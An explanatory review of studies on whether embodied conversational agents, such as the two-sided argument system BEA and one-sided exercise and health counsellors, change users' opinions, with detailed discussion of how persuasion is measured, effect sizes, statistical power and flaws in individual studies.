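# Whether embodied conversational agents that suggest arguments change users' opinions, and how persuasion by artificial agents is measured

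## What the agents do and what counts as a change of opinion

An embodied conversational agent is a program that converses with people through a visible character, usually one that speaks, gestures or changes its facial expression. Some of these programs supply arguments on disputed questions. Suppose a user talks with one of them about the claim that marriage is an outdated institution. She first rates her agreement with the claim on a scale from 1 (totally disagree) to 5 (totally agree), and chooses 2. She asks the character, an animated woman on the screen, for an argument in favour of the claim. The character says aloud that fewer people now call themselves religious, so a custom that religion upheld has lost much of its purpose. The user asks for evidence and for an argument on the other side, and carries on for half an hour. When she rates her agreement again afterwards, she still chooses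 2.

The user is invented, but the debate is real. In *Natural Language Understanding for Argumentative Dialogue Systems in the Opinion Building Domain*, Abro, Rach and colleagues (2021) used it in a program that offers points for and against without trying to persuade. Such a program is an argumentative dialogue system, which leads a user through a stored or generated set of arguments on one question. The point about religion is an argument suggestion, an argument that a system offers a user to consider or use. The user asked for this one, but other systems make suggestions unasked, for instance when a user has listened only to the side she already favours.

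A two-sided agent offers arguments both for and against a position, while a one-sided agent argues for a single position. The animated film critics in *Is Two Better than One?* (Kantharaju, De Franco and colleagues, 2018) were one-sided, because they tried to interest people in a particular film. The character in *Predicting Persuasive Effectiveness for Multimodal Behavior Adaptation using Bipolar Weighted Argument Graphs* (Weber, Janowski and colleagues, 2020) voices points on both sides of a question. It still belongs with the one-sided agents, because the program first assigns it a stance and it varies its emotional expression to win the user over to that stance.

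Definitions of embodiment also vary. *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents* (2026) includes physical bodies, and therefore robots. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) use "embodied conversational interface" to mean a visible avatar combined with a synthetic voice and spoken exchange.

### Five outcomes

Whether the character persuaded the user depends on which of the user's answers we look at. The table lists five outcomes for this user that studies of persuasion often fail to distinguish.

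| Outcome | What researchers ask or observe | The invented user |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived argument quality | How good, relevant or well chosen were the arguments? | 5 out of 5 |
| Perceived persuasiveness | How convincing was the argument, or the character? | 4 out of 5 |
| Opinion | Is marriage an outdated institution? (before and after) | 2, then 2: no change |
| Behavioural intention | Do you plan to marry? | Yes, then yes |
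| Behaviour | Does she marry? | Nobody follows up |

Her answers are consistent. She may think the point about religion is a good one and still not change her opinion, because religion was never her reason for valuing marriage. She may have known the argument for years and already considered it when she first answered 2. A strong argument on the other side may have offset its effect, or her opinion may have shifted by less than one point on the scale. Another user might find the arguments poor but still go from 2 to 3 after thinking of a friend's divorce while listening.

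The first two outcomes are ratings of the message or the messenger. They are easy to collect because one questionnaire at the end is enough. Weber and colleagues' character collects ratings during the conversation. After each argument, the user presses a button for "convincing", "neutral" or "not convincing", and the program uses these presses to calculate the user's current stance on the whole question. The system of Abro and colleagues makes a similar calculation from the arguments a user prefers or rejects. A stance calculated this way is inferred from ratings and may differ from the opinion the user would report. Our user could press "convincing" ten times in a row, and the program would move her calculated stance even if her own answer to the opinion question stayed at 2. Weber and colleagues ran a study with 48 people to check their prediction, as researchers should before treating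 a calculated stance as an opinion.

Opinion, which psychologists usually call attitude, is measured by asking people about the topic itself. Measured opinion change is the difference between a person's answers before and after the conversation, or the difference afterwards between people who had the conversation and people who did not. Intention is what people say they will do, and behaviour is what they do. Some measures fall between intention and behaviour. For example, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn had people choose between products in a simulated shop. Such a choice is more concrete than a stated plan, but it is arguably not behaviour, because nobody bought or received anything. Their results also depended on which outcome they measured. All four of their talking characters raised the number of sustainable products people picked, compared with no conversation, but only one, a beluga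 whale, raised scores on environmental attitudes straight after the session.

The literature thoroughly mixes these outcomes. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled twelve comparisons between human persuaders and large language models, the text-generating programs behind current chatbots. One comparison measured behaviour (whether people complied with the persuader in a quiz), one measured intention, and ten are labelled "attitude", though two of those ten are ratings of how effective a message seemed. Where a study offered several outcomes, Hölbling and colleagues took the one closest to real change, and they warn that perceived effectiveness may overstate persuasion. Ratings and opinion change can differ, as they did for Kantharaju and colleagues, whose participants called one arrangement of characters persuasive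 but changed their opinions most under another.

### How researchers look for change

The simplest design asks one group the same question before and after the conversation. Kantharaju and colleagues describe a variant in which people rank a list of preferences twice, and the difference between the rankings measures persuasion. In both designs, anything else that happens between the two answers can also affect the result. The first question may itself make people think about the topic. Some participants guess what the researchers hope to find and adjust their second answer to match, which is known as a demand effect.

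A control group solves part of this problem. Its members answer the same questions at the same interval but do not receive the arguments or the agent under test, so any change they show must come from something else, and researchers can subtract it. Random assignment makes this comparison fair. If users picked their own interface, those who chose a talking character might already differ from the rest, but with random assignment such differences even out as the groups grow. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn randomly assigned 576 people in the United States to one of four talking characters, a text chatbot or no conversation, and measured everyone before and after.

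What a study can show depends on its comparison group. In *The Influence of Avatar Interfaces on Argumentative Dialogues*, Aicher, Weber and colleagues (2023) had 46 people discuss marriage with a speaking avatar and 38 discuss it in a text window, with both groups drawing on the same store of arguments. A difference between the groups would tell us something about the avatar. If there were no difference, the comparison could not show whether the arguments had changed opinions in both groups or in neither, because no group went without arguments. Comparisons between interfaces have another limit, which Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn describe in their own study. Their plain avatar and text chatbot had the same facts and a similarly neutral persona, but the avatar added a picture, a synthetic voice and spoken input. The comparison therefore tests these features together and cannot separate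 the effect of the face from that of the voice.

### The units

The most direct way to measure a change of opinion is in scale points. Suppose users who talk to an agent move on average from 2.4 to 2.8 on the five-point marriage question, while a control group moves from 2.4 to 2.5. The agent's effect is then 0.4 minus 0.1, or 0.3 scale points.

That figure means little beside one from a study with a different scale, and the scales do differ: the twelve comparisons in Hölbling and colleagues include five-point scales, a 101-point scale and plain proportions. The usual remedy is to divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average:

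effect in SD = difference in scale points ÷ standard deviation

If the answers to the marriage question have a standard deviation of 1.2, the invented effect is 0.3 ÷ 1.2 = 0.25 SD. Multiplying by the standard deviation converts the effect back to points, so on a scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 30, 0.25 SD is 7.5 points. Papers often report this unit as Cohen's *d*, or as Hedges' *g*, which adds a correction for small samples. Effects in SD can mislead because they also depend on how much people's answers vary. Among people who nearly agree with one another, with a standard deviation of 0.6, the same shift of 0.3 points is 0.5 SD and looks twice as large.

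The term "percentage point" has two meanings in this field. If the share of people who agree with a claim goes from 30 to 36 per cent, it has risen by six percentage points. Researchers who use a scale from 0 to 100 sometimes also call its marks percentage points. A shift of six then means that the average answer moved six marks, which can happen through a small change in everyone's answer, without six people in a hundred changing sides.

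Small laboratory studies often report a fourth unit, the effect size *r* from a rank test. Answers on a five-point scale rarely follow a bell curve, so researchers rank all the answers from lowest to highest and test whether one group tends to rank higher. The test yields a number *z*, which measures how far the ranks depart from what chance would produce, and *r* is *z* divided by the square root of the number of participants. Aicher and colleagues asked 84 participants for their overall impression of the system, which is a separate measure from their opinions about marriage. Users of the avatar gave it 3.67 out of 5 and users of the text window 3.17, with a *p* value of .047, meaning that if the interface made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up in slightly under one study in twenty. That *p* value corresponds to a *z* of about 1.99, and dividing by the square root of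 84, about 9.17, gives the paper's *r* of .216, up to rounding. The standard deviations in the two groups were close to 1, so the half-point gap is also about 0.5 SD, more than twice what a reader would infer by mistaking .216 for a fraction of a standard deviation.

### Why a face might matter

One reason to expect embodiment to have an effect is that people apply to computers the social rules they follow with one another. Nass (1992), in *Computers Are Social Actors*, reported experiments in which people who knew computers well judged them by such rules, including the rule that praise from others is worth more than self-praise. In another well-known experiment, people rated a computer more favourably when it asked the questions itself than when a different computer or a sheet of paper did. A body should strengthen this tendency, and *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents* describes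 users as tending to treat embodied agents more like people. The theory therefore predicts higher ratings for a character with a face, partly out of politeness, especially if the character is still on the screen when the questionnaire appears. Its prediction for opinions depends on the agent. A one-sided character should draw users towards its position, much as a trusted acquaintance would, but a two-sided one has no position, so the theory gives no reason to expect a shift in either direction. The review *Interactive Communication* (2025) also reports evidence that people treat conversational agents in general much as they treat humans, and if plain text already triggers the social rules, a face can add less.

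In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, people with the motivation and knowledge to weigh a message respond to its arguments (the central route), while others respond to surface cues such as the speaker's credibility or charm (the peripheral route). Weber and colleagues apply this to virtual characters by treating what the character says as the central route and how it expresses itself as the peripheral route. The model therefore predicts that a face will influence both the ratings and the opinions of users who care little about the question, while the quality of the arguments will decide both for users who think hard. Kantharaju and colleagues describe an experiment in which Harkins and Petty found that three strong arguments persuaded people more when three speakers delivered them than when one did, and three weak arguments persuaded them less, apparently because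 additional speakers made the audience think harder. If a lively character has the same effect, it will make good arguments more persuasive but backfire when the arguments are bad. Petty and Cacioppo also expected opinions formed by weighing arguments to last longer and guide behaviour better than opinions based on cues, which is a reason to measure again after some weeks.

The model also bears on the choice of topic, because researchers in this field prefer questions that people don't feel strongly about. Aicher and colleagues chose marriage partly because more pressing issues stir up strong emotions and biases. Weber and colleagues' character argues about whether a hotel is worth visiting, and Kantharaju and colleagues wrote descriptions of nine films that do not exist. Avoiding strong opinions makes sense, since firm prior views could hide any effect of the agent. But surface cues can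 also have the most influence when people have little at stake. If an agent's face doesn't shift opinions on such questions, in a study large enough to detect a shift, it is unlikely to do so on abortion or immigration. An effect with imaginary films, however, is only weak evidence that a face would shift opinions on those topics.

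## Embodied agents that suggest arguments on both sides

The debate about marriage comes from BEA (Building Engaging Argumentation), a program that researchers at the universities of Ulm, Augsburg and Bamberg built to help people form an opinion without pushing them towards one. An animated woman, also called BEA, speaks for the program. The researchers have compared her with a text window and with a version of her that hardly moves, and both times users rated the livelier version higher. Her effect on their opinions is much harder to judge, because the groups were small and every participant heard arguments.

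### How BEA holds a conversation

BEA's arguments come from Debatabase, an online collection of debates. The debate on marriage has 72 components, which form a tree. The root is the major claim that marriage is an outdated institution. Ten claims support or attack the major claim, and 61 premises each support or attack a claim or another premise. Every component except the root has exactly one parent, so the program can tell which side a premise is on by following the links upwards. A premise that attacks a claim against the major claim counts as support for the major claim.

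In an overview of the project, Aicher, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *BEA*, describe how a turn of conversation works:

1. The user makes a request in her own words, for example for an argument in favour. Depending on the version, she types it or says it aloud.
2. A classifier sorts the sentence into one of a handful of moves. She can ask for an argument in favour, ask for one against, go back up a level in the tree, or agree or disagree with what she has just heard. In some versions she can also ask for a suggestion without naming a side.
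3. The dialogue manager, which keeps track of the user's place in the tree and of what she has heard, checks that the move is possible. It then picks at random from the components that fit the request.
4. The program puts the stored text of that component into a template with a linking phrase, such as "This claim is supported by the argument that", and the character says it in a synthetic voice with moving lips.

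This design predates the use of large language models to write arguments. *Opinion building based on the argumentative dialogue system BEA* (Aicher, Rach and colleagues, 2021) presented an earlier version, and the later ones still take every argument from the stored tree. The classifier includes BERT, an early language model from Google, but only to sort requests. Users therefore cannot introduce their own arguments or get answers to objections that the database does not cover. This rigidity is useful for an experiment because the researchers know every argument the character can present, and two groups can draw on exactly the same ones.

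No new experiment with BEA seems to have followed in 2025 or 2026. The University of Bamberg added the overview by Aicher and colleagues to its repository in 2025, but the text dates from 2024. Work on such agents continues at Ulm, where Schindler's staff page, *M.Sc. Carolin Schindler*, lists a student thesis topic on how to make one convincing.

### Suggesting the other side

BEA presents every argument neutrally, whereas most programs that argue with people are designed to win. In the overview, Aicher and colleagues explain that they chose this approach because people tend to defend the views they already hold, so an agent that argues the opposite view may provoke resistance instead of reflection.

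It can still suggest an argument that the user did not ask for. To decide when, the program keeps a score that the researchers call reflective user engagement. One ingredient is the user's stance on the major claim, which the program calculates from her clicks on "agree" and "disagree" and which runs from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The other is her focus, *F*, which is negative if she has mostly heard arguments against the claim and positive if she has mostly heard arguments for it:

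score = 1 − | stance − (1 − (*F* + 1) ÷ 2) |

The score is high when people listen to the side they disagree with. For example, a hypothetical user with a stance of 0.25 mildly disagrees that marriage is outdated. Her score is 0.55 if she has mostly heard arguments on her own side (a focus of −0.4), and 0.95 if she has mostly heard the other side (a focus of +0.4). When she requests another argument on her own side, the program calculates how each available argument would change the score. If an argument from the other side would raise it most, the program proposes looking at the opposite point of view, and she can accept or refuse.

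The researchers tried this on 58 people recruited online, who used BEA through a text window. The program made suggestions to 30 of them and none to the other 28. Users accepted 201 of its 262 suggestions. In the group that received suggestions, 24 people heard more arguments against their own view than for it, compared with 15 in the other group (*p* = .032). So most people will listen to the other side when a program offers it politely, at least on marriage and in a study. The group with suggestions also had higher engagement scores, but this adds little, because the program picks its suggestions to raise that score. Aicher and colleagues report no test of whether the extra arguments changed anyone's opinion.

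### The avatar and the text window

In the 2023 experiment, 84 people discussed marriage online with either a speaking avatar or a text window. They were native English speakers from the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia. All typed their requests and had to select at least ten arguments. Aicher and colleagues found that users of the avatar gave a better overall rating, thought the dialogue more natural (3.52 against 3.03 out of 5), felt more engaged (3.40 against 2.83) and considered the session more worthwhile (3.38 against 2.86). One user of the text window said that the system "might as well have been a list of pros and cons".

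The avatar depended on an external server that sometimes lagged, and its users complained much more than the text group that the system reacted too slowly (3.29 against 2.19). They also spent longer with the program, averaging 32.5 minutes compared with 21 in the text group. The researchers attributed the extra time to the lag and to listening being slower than reading, so it may not reflect greater interest.

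The results on trust are mixed. Users of the avatar agreed more with "I trust the system" (3.44 against 2.97), but the two groups gave almost the same answer on whether they could rely on it (2.96 and 2.94). The other two differences concerned automated systems in general. Users of the avatar thought more highly of how such systems work and saw less need for caution with unfamiliar ones. Half an hour with BEA may have caused these differences, but the groups may also have differed from the start, because these items measure a general readiness to trust machines that people largely have before they take part. The paper does not explain how the researchers divided participants into the two groups.

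Participants answered 63 items, including the overall rating. If the avatar made no difference to any of them, about three would still fall below *p* = .05 by chance. Eleven did, eight in the avatar's favour and three against it. Aicher and colleagues call the study exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests. The strictest common correction divides the threshold of .05 by the number of tests, which gives .0008 here. The only result that could meet that threshold is the complaint that the avatar was slow. The eight favourable results probably reflect some real effect, since chance alone would rarely produce so many in one direction, but none of them is reliable on its own.

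The results in Aicher and colleagues' paper don't support the abstract's claim that the avatar's appeal also influenced how users perceived the quality of the arguments. On whether the arguments were conclusive, average ratings were 3.21 with the avatar and 3.06 without it (*p* = .419). Ratings of whether the information was true were also similar (3.67 and 3.61), and the text group rated it as slightly more complete. The results also don't support the claim that users found the avatar system significantly more appealing, because none of the three items on aesthetic appeal showed a significant difference.

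The researchers asked participants for their opinions before the conversation, but the 2023 paper does not report whether these changed. In the 2024 overview, Aicher and colleagues write that they asked again afterwards and found no significant difference in opinion, either between the groups or between the answers given before and after. They do not give average opinion scores, so readers cannot tell whether opinions stayed the same or changed too little for the test to detect. Average interest in the topic rose from 3.56 to 3.81 with the avatar and barely changed with text.

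### What gestures did to the ratings

The avatar in the 2023 study moved its hands as it spoke, and the next experiment isolated that feature. *Exploring the Impact of Non-Verbal Virtual Agent Behavior on User Engagement* (Aicher, Matsuda and colleagues, 2024) describes a university laboratory study of 56 people aged 22 to 41, who were paid ten dollars each. This time participants spoke their requests aloud and had to hear at least 20 arguments. On average they heard about 22 in 34 minutes. The character gestured for 27 participants, while for the other 29 it moved its lips, occasionally shifted its weight and otherwise stood nearly still. Nobody told the participants that there were two versions.

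The researchers chose gestures that would not favour a side. Following criteria from two independent experts, they excluded any that could express an emotion or a judgement, such as crossed arms or a thumbs up, and kept the hands below shoulder height unless the character was pointing at something above. They used 25 general-purpose gestures, mostly small hand beats in time with the speech, and a few that pointed to parts of the screen. The gestures accompanied the phrases that introduced an argument and were unrelated to its content. The character's face stayed neutral and friendly because earlier research had found that expressive faces influence trust and decisions. As in 2023, the topic was marriage, so that strong feelings would not mask the character's influence.

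The table shows the main results. All items use five-point scales.

| | Gestures (27 people) | Nearly still (29 people) | *p* for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impression of the system | 3.74 | 2.90 | .004 |
| I liked the suggested arguments | 3.44 | 2.38 | .005 |
| The arguments fitted my preference | 3.48 | 2.79 | .054 |
| The arguments were well chosen | 3.59 | 2.48 | below .001 |
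| The arguments were relevant | 3.96 | 2.97 | below .001 |
| Too many bad arguments | 2.04 | 3.21 | .003 |
| I did not like any of the arguments | 1.81 | 2.69 | .009 |
| I trust the system | 3.26 | 2.78 | .080 |
| Interest in the topic, before and after | 3.04, then 3.96 | 2.97, then 2.76 | below .001 (after) |
| Marriage is outdated, before and after | 2.89, then 3.15 | 2.86, then 3.07 | .764 (after) |

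Both groups drew on the same set of arguments with the same wording, but users who saw gestures rated the arguments higher. If we reverse the two negative items and average all six ratings, these users gave 3.77 on a five-point scale and the others gave 2.79. That gap of about one point is very large, and the effect size that Aicher and colleagues report for it, *r* = .683, is among the largest in the study.

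Participants who saw gestures also thought that the system responded faster and more flexibly, although the two versions did not differ in either respect. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a favourable impression of one feature spreads to unrelated ones. The ratings of the arguments may well reflect the same effect, with users judging the arguments relevant because they enjoyed the conversation.

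Part of the gap may also arise because an animated figure that talks for half an hour while barely moving her arms is odd. The group that saw her rated the system 2.90 overall, lower than the 3.17 that the text window received in 2023, and their interest in marriage fell slightly during the session. The two experiments differed too much for a firm comparison, but stiffness could have lowered the ratings more than gestures raised them.

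### One sample, two papers

The same researchers published a companion paper in 2024, and it also reports an experiment with 56 people, a gesturing agent and a debate on marriage. It would be easy to count it as a second confirmation. But it describes four groups, of 13 and 14 people with gestures and of 15 and 14 without:

13 + 14 = 27 and 15 + 14 = 29

These group sizes match those of the gesture study, as do the ages, the numbers of men and women, and the average session length, to the second. Weighted by group size, the average opinions after the conversation are 3.15 with gestures and 3.07 without, exactly as in the other paper. Both papers therefore report the same experiment, so its results count only once here.

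The companion paper reports a second difference between the participants, which the gesture paper does not mention. For half of them, the program chose arguments to draw them out of what the researchers call a self-imposed filter bubble, which forms when people seek out information that fits their views and ignore the rest. Algorithms create the usual kind of filter bubble by showing people more of what they have clicked on before.

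To detect such a bubble, the program sorts the arguments into ten subtopics, such as children, divorce and religion, and tracks four quantities for each:

- **Reflective engagement** rises as the user hears more arguments, particularly if she balances the two sides or explores the one she disagrees with. The formula is more elaborate than the one in the overview, but the idea is the same.
- **Personal relevance** is the user's own rating of how much the subtopic matters to her.
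- **True knowledge** is the share of the arguments on the subtopic that she has heard from the program and did not know before.
- **False knowledge** starts at 1 and falls whenever she says that an argument is factually wrong.

The closer all four values are to zero, the more likely the program rates the user to be in a bubble. After five requests, it starts comparing her values with averages from an earlier online study. If hers are low, it overrides her requests. For example, if she asks for an argument against the claim, it may say that the opposing view deserves a hearing and present an argument in favour, choosing the one that most increases her reflective engagement and true knowledge. If her values are high, she usually gets what she asked for. The other half of the participants got what they asked for unless the program detected that they were losing interest, in which case it switched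 to a subtopic they seemed to like.

| Arguments chosen to | Character | People | Rating of the arguments | Opinion before and after | Reflective engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suit the user's interests | Nearly still | 15 | 3.12 | 3.07, then 3.33 | 0.291 |
| Break the filter bubble | Nearly still | 14 | 2.42 | 2.64, then 2.79 | 0.472 |
| Suit the user's interests | Gestures | 13 | 3.96 | 2.92, then 3.31 | 0.305 |
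| Break the filter bubble | Gestures | 14 | 3.60 | 2.86, then 3.00 | 0.473 |

The researchers conclude from the last column that their policy breaks the bubble, but reflective engagement is calculated from the arguments users hear, which the policy itself chooses. A user who asks for one side and receives the other gets a higher score whether or not she thinks about the argument. True knowledge has the same problem. Personal relevance and false knowledge do depend on what users say, but the differences there were tiny (0.80 against 0.78, and 0.99 against 0.97). False knowledge is also a weak measure because the program treats its database as correct by definition. In the paper's sample conversation, an invented user objects that a survey figure from 2007 is probably out of date, and a real user who marked that figure as wrong would count as misinformed.

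The *p* values in this comparison also seem too small. The paper reports *p* < .001 for reflective engagement, but a difference of 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.26 would give about .07 in an ordinary test with 14 or 15 people per group. The tests presumably treated several measurements from each person as if they came from different people, which makes chance differences look statistically significant.

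The gesturing and nearly still groups had the same split between the two policies, so the split cannot explain why people preferred the arguments that came with gestures. Gestures raised ratings more for unwanted arguments (1.2 points) than for those that suited the user (0.8 points). People who received unwanted arguments from the nearly still character gave the lowest ratings.

In the companion paper, users who saw gestures liked the arguments more and found them more relevant, but did not think them noticeably stronger. Averaged over the groups, agreement that the arguments were conclusive was 3.00 with gestures and 2.86 without, a small gap similar to the one between avatar and text in 2023. Ratings of whether the information was true did not differ significantly either. If opinions depend more on how strong people think an argument is than on how much they enjoy hearing it, these ratings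 give little reason to expect gestures to change users' opinions.

### How large an effect could have gone unnoticed

Aicher and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the gesture study. Since opinions after the conversation did not differ significantly between the groups, they write that gestures improve the perception of the content without manipulating users' opinions or their trust. In the companion paper, the researchers even hypothesize that opinions will not differ significantly, and they report that the data confirm this. Such a hypothesis is easy to confirm with 13 to 15 people per group, because a significant difference is less likely to appear in smaller groups.

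The avatar and gesture studies found almost the same difference between groups on the item "I trust the system", but reached different conclusions, largely because they had different numbers of participants. The difference of 0.47 points in the avatar study was significant with 84 people, and the researchers concluded that an avatar increases trust. In the gesture study, which had 56 people, a difference of 0.48 points was not significant, and the researchers concluded that gestures do not affect trust.

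How large a difference in opinion could the gesture study have found? The chance that a study detects an effect of a given size, if the effect exists, is its statistical power, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. For two groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the smallest difference that meets this standard is approximately

detectable difference in SD = 2.8 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which corresponds to the usual threshold of *p* = .05, and 0.84, which gives an 80 per cent chance of passing it. With groups of 27 and 29 people, the square root is 0.267, so the detectable difference is 0.75 SD. Opinions after the conversation had a standard deviation of about 0.97 points, so gestures would have had to move the average by nearly three quarters of a point. Few people would expect so large an effect from small, neutral hand movements. The avatar study, with groups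 of 46 and 38, was only slightly more sensitive, with a detectable difference of 0.61 SD.

Now suppose that gestures really do shift opinions by 0.36 SD. On this scale that is about a third of a point, as if one user in three had moved up a step because of them. The study had roughly one chance in four of detecting such an effect. Turned around, the formula gives the size of study that would have been needed:

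people per group = 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.36)² ≈ 121

That is more than four times as many people as took part. Average final opinions differed by 0.08 points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about −0.4 to +0.6. A very large effect of gestures on the average opinion is therefore unlikely, but the study provides little evidence for or against a moderate one. Comparing how far each person's opinion moved would have made the study more sensitive, since final answers also reflect where people started.

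Another reason for caution about the null result is that the character gestured equally for arguments on both sides. Even if gestures made every argument more influential, the effects could cancel out in the average.

The two groups' answers before and after the conversation also deserve a closer look. With gestures, agreement that marriage is outdated rose by 0.26 points (*p* = .070), and without them by 0.21 (*p* = .083). Aicher and colleagues treat both as no change, because neither is below .05. But these are two separate groups of people, and both moved in the same direction by nearly the same amount. Stouffer's method combines such results. It converts each *p* value into a *z* value, here 1.81 and 1.73, adds them and divides by the square root of the number of results:

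(1.81 + 1.73) ÷ √2 ≈ 2.5

This corresponds to a *p* of roughly .01. Overall, the 56 participants probably came to agree slightly more that marriage is outdated, by just under a quarter of a point. This calculation merits somewhat less weight because one would think to do it only after seeing that both results lean the same way. Still, "no significant change" in each half of the sample poorly describes what happened in the whole sample.

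As in the avatar study, both groups heard arguments, so the shift could have come from the arguments, from thinking about marriage for half an hour, or from a demand effect. Separating these explanations would have required a third group that answered the same question twice, half an hour apart, and talked to the character about something else in between.

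## Embodied agents that argue for one side

A character that argues for one side, unlike BEA, should shift people's average answer towards its position if it persuades them. Researchers have tested this for about twenty years, mostly with scripted characters and often on health topics. In several studies people moved towards the agent's side, but it is much less clear that the agent's face or body contributed to the change.

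### A counsellor for exercise

*Persuading Users through Counseling Dialogue with a Conversational Agent* (Schulman and Bickmore, 2009) describes an agent called Elizabeth that argues for regular exercise. Schulman and Bickmore randomly assigned 47 people to different versions of the agent. For 22 of them, Elizabeth was an animated figure with a synthetic voice, gestures and facial expressions. The other 25 read nearly the same words as text. Everyone chose replies from a menu. The text group did this by touching the screen, while the others read their choice aloud and a hidden researcher entered it, so that speech recognition errors would not affect the comparison.

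The researchers also varied how the agent introduced itself. Half the participants had about 20 turns of small talk with it, on topics such as the weather, and the rest exchanged only four lines. After this introduction, participants ranked ten statements by how much each would matter in deciding whether to start exercising, heard the agent's case in a conversation of about 30 turns, and ranked the statements again.

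Seven of the statements counted towards a score from 1 to 10, which rose when people moved the agent's arguments up the list. A ranking prevents people from simply agreeing with everything, but it measures only the relative weight of the reasons, so someone who comes to find all of them more compelling gets the same score as before. Three statements also counted in reverse, including "Exercise is important even if it is time-consuming", so participants could lose points if the agent convinced them that exercise is worth the time.

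| Elizabeth | Small talk first | People | Change in score | Rating of the argument (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | No | 13 | +0.41 | 6.44 |
| Text | Yes | 12 | +0.20 | 5.99 |
| Animated | No | 9 | +0.83 | 5.87 |
| Animated | Yes | 13 | −0.03 | 6.56 |

Overall, the score rose by about 0.3 points (*p* = .004). Small talk reduced the gain (*p* = .03). The average rise, weighted by group size, was 0.58 points without small talk and 0.08 with it. The animated figure made no measurable difference, as scores rose by an average of 0.32 points among participants who saw it and 0.31 among those who read text.

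Those two averages are nearly identical, but the study was too small to rule out an effect of the face. With groups of 22 and 25, the formula from the previous section gives a detectable difference of 0.82 SD, or about 0.65 points here. If the face had doubled the effect of the arguments, from 0.3 to 0.6 points, the study would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the difference. The interaction between small talk and the face was not significant, and the group with the largest change had nine members, so the table is weak evidence that small talk does harm mainly when it comes from a character with a face.

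Schulman and Bickmore had expected small talk to build a relationship and so make the agent more persuasive, but it did not make people feel significantly closer to the agent. The researchers suggest that most people care enough about exercise to think it through for themselves, and that friendly overtures can then backfire. Opinions changed most in the group that rated the argument lowest and did not change in the group that rated it highest.

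The study had no control group that ranked the statements twice without hearing the agent's arguments, so part of the overall rise may be a demand effect. The researchers put all the questionnaires on a separate computer so that the agent would not seem to be asking for ratings of itself, which might have led participants to answer politely.

### How lifelike the character needs to be

Three years earlier, in *Can a Virtual Cat Persuade You?*, Zanbaka and Goolkasian, with Larry Hodges, tested whether a speaker needs to look human to persuade people. Participants heard a persuasive passage from a real person, a virtual human, or a virtual character that looked like a cat or an ogre. The virtual speakers had bodies but did not converse with participants. They changed attitudes as much as the real people did, and participants rated them more favourably.

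A larger experiment from the same university as Elizabeth tested different elements of realism separately. Parmar, Ólafsson and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Combinatorics of Virtual Agent Design Space to Maximize Persuasion*, had 305 people in the United States talk online with an animated counsellor. For about ten minutes, it made the case for appointing a health care proxy, someone who makes medical decisions for a person no longer able to make them. All twelve versions of the counsellor used the same script. They combined a recorded human voice or a synthetic one, a realistic or a cartoon look, and one of three kinds of movement: lip movement only, gestures from a standard library, or movements an animator had copied by hand from a real counsellor.

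The outcome measured was behavioural intention. At the start and end of the conversation, the character asked people to rate, on a ten-point scale, how committed they were to getting a proxy.

| Movement | Satisfaction with the agent (out of 7) | Change in intention |
|---|---|---|
| Lips only | 4.44 | +1.35 |
| Library gestures | 4.96 | −0.04 |
| Animated by hand | 5.08 | +0.41 |

People liked the moving characters better, as BEA's users did, but the character that stood still changed their intentions most. It beat the character with library gestures by about 0.7 SD, a large effect. The human voice made people trust the agent more and find the information more credible, but did not affect their intentions. Parmar and colleagues had not predicted the result for movement. They attribute it to gestures distracting people from the content in a short session full of information.

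That is plausible, but the finding needs a replication before anyone designs a counsellor around it. Participants started at an average of 7.35 out of 10, which left many of them little room to rise, and the paper does not report the three groups' starting points separately. Judging from the published statistics, the analysis of intentions covered only about 230 of the 305 people, and the paper does not explain what happened to the rest. The character itself also asked the question, so participants may have answered out of politeness, which the separate computer was meant to prevent in Elizabeth's case.

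### Gender and culture

If people treat characters as social beings, who a character appears to be could affect how persuasive it is. Zanbaka and Goolkasian found that men were more persuaded by female speakers and women by male ones, whether the speaker was real or virtual. Kantharaju and colleagues, however, cite *Virtual Humans and Persuasion*, an experiment published by Guadagno and colleagues in 2007, as evidence that people are more influenced by a virtual character of their own gender. In Kantharaju and colleagues' own film study, the characters' gender made no significant difference.

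Contradictory results like these are common when studies are small and their data can be split by the gender of both speaker and listener. A far larger experiment, reported in *The Sound of Persuasion*, suggests that any general effect of the speaker's gender is slight. In it, 4,300 people talked by phone with AI agents that tried to change their view on a political topic. The agents had no visible body and all used the same prompt, but each was randomly assigned a male or female voice. Overall, the gender of the voice did not affect persuasion. If the two groups were equal in size, the study could reliably have detected a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. However, female voices were less persuasive when they argued for positions that clash with gender stereotypes, so the match between speaker and message seems to matter more than the speaker's gender alone.

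An experiment on culture suggests the same, though its evidence is much weaker. For *Argumentation is More Important than Appearance for Designing Culturally Tailored Virtual Agents*, Murali, Shamekhi and colleagues (2020) built two animated exercise coaches. Angela looked American and had an American accent, while Raveena looked Indian and spoke Indian English. Each could use either of two sets of arguments. One set appealed to the individual (e.g. exercise improves mood and looks), and the other appealed to family and friends (e.g. a healthier person can take better care of relatives). The 40 participants, who were born in India and had moved to the United States at 16 or later, each talked with one coach for 20 minutes.

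Murali and colleagues measured self-efficacy and decisional balance before and after the coaching. Self-efficacy is people's confidence that they can exercise, and decisional balance, which is closer to an opinion, is how they weigh the advantages of exercise against the drawbacks. Self-efficacy rose more when the coach's appearance and arguments belonged to the same culture, even if that culture was American (*p* < .001). Decisional balance improved most when both were Indian (*p* = .045 for the interaction). Satisfaction with the coach depended only on the arguments and was higher with the Indian ones.

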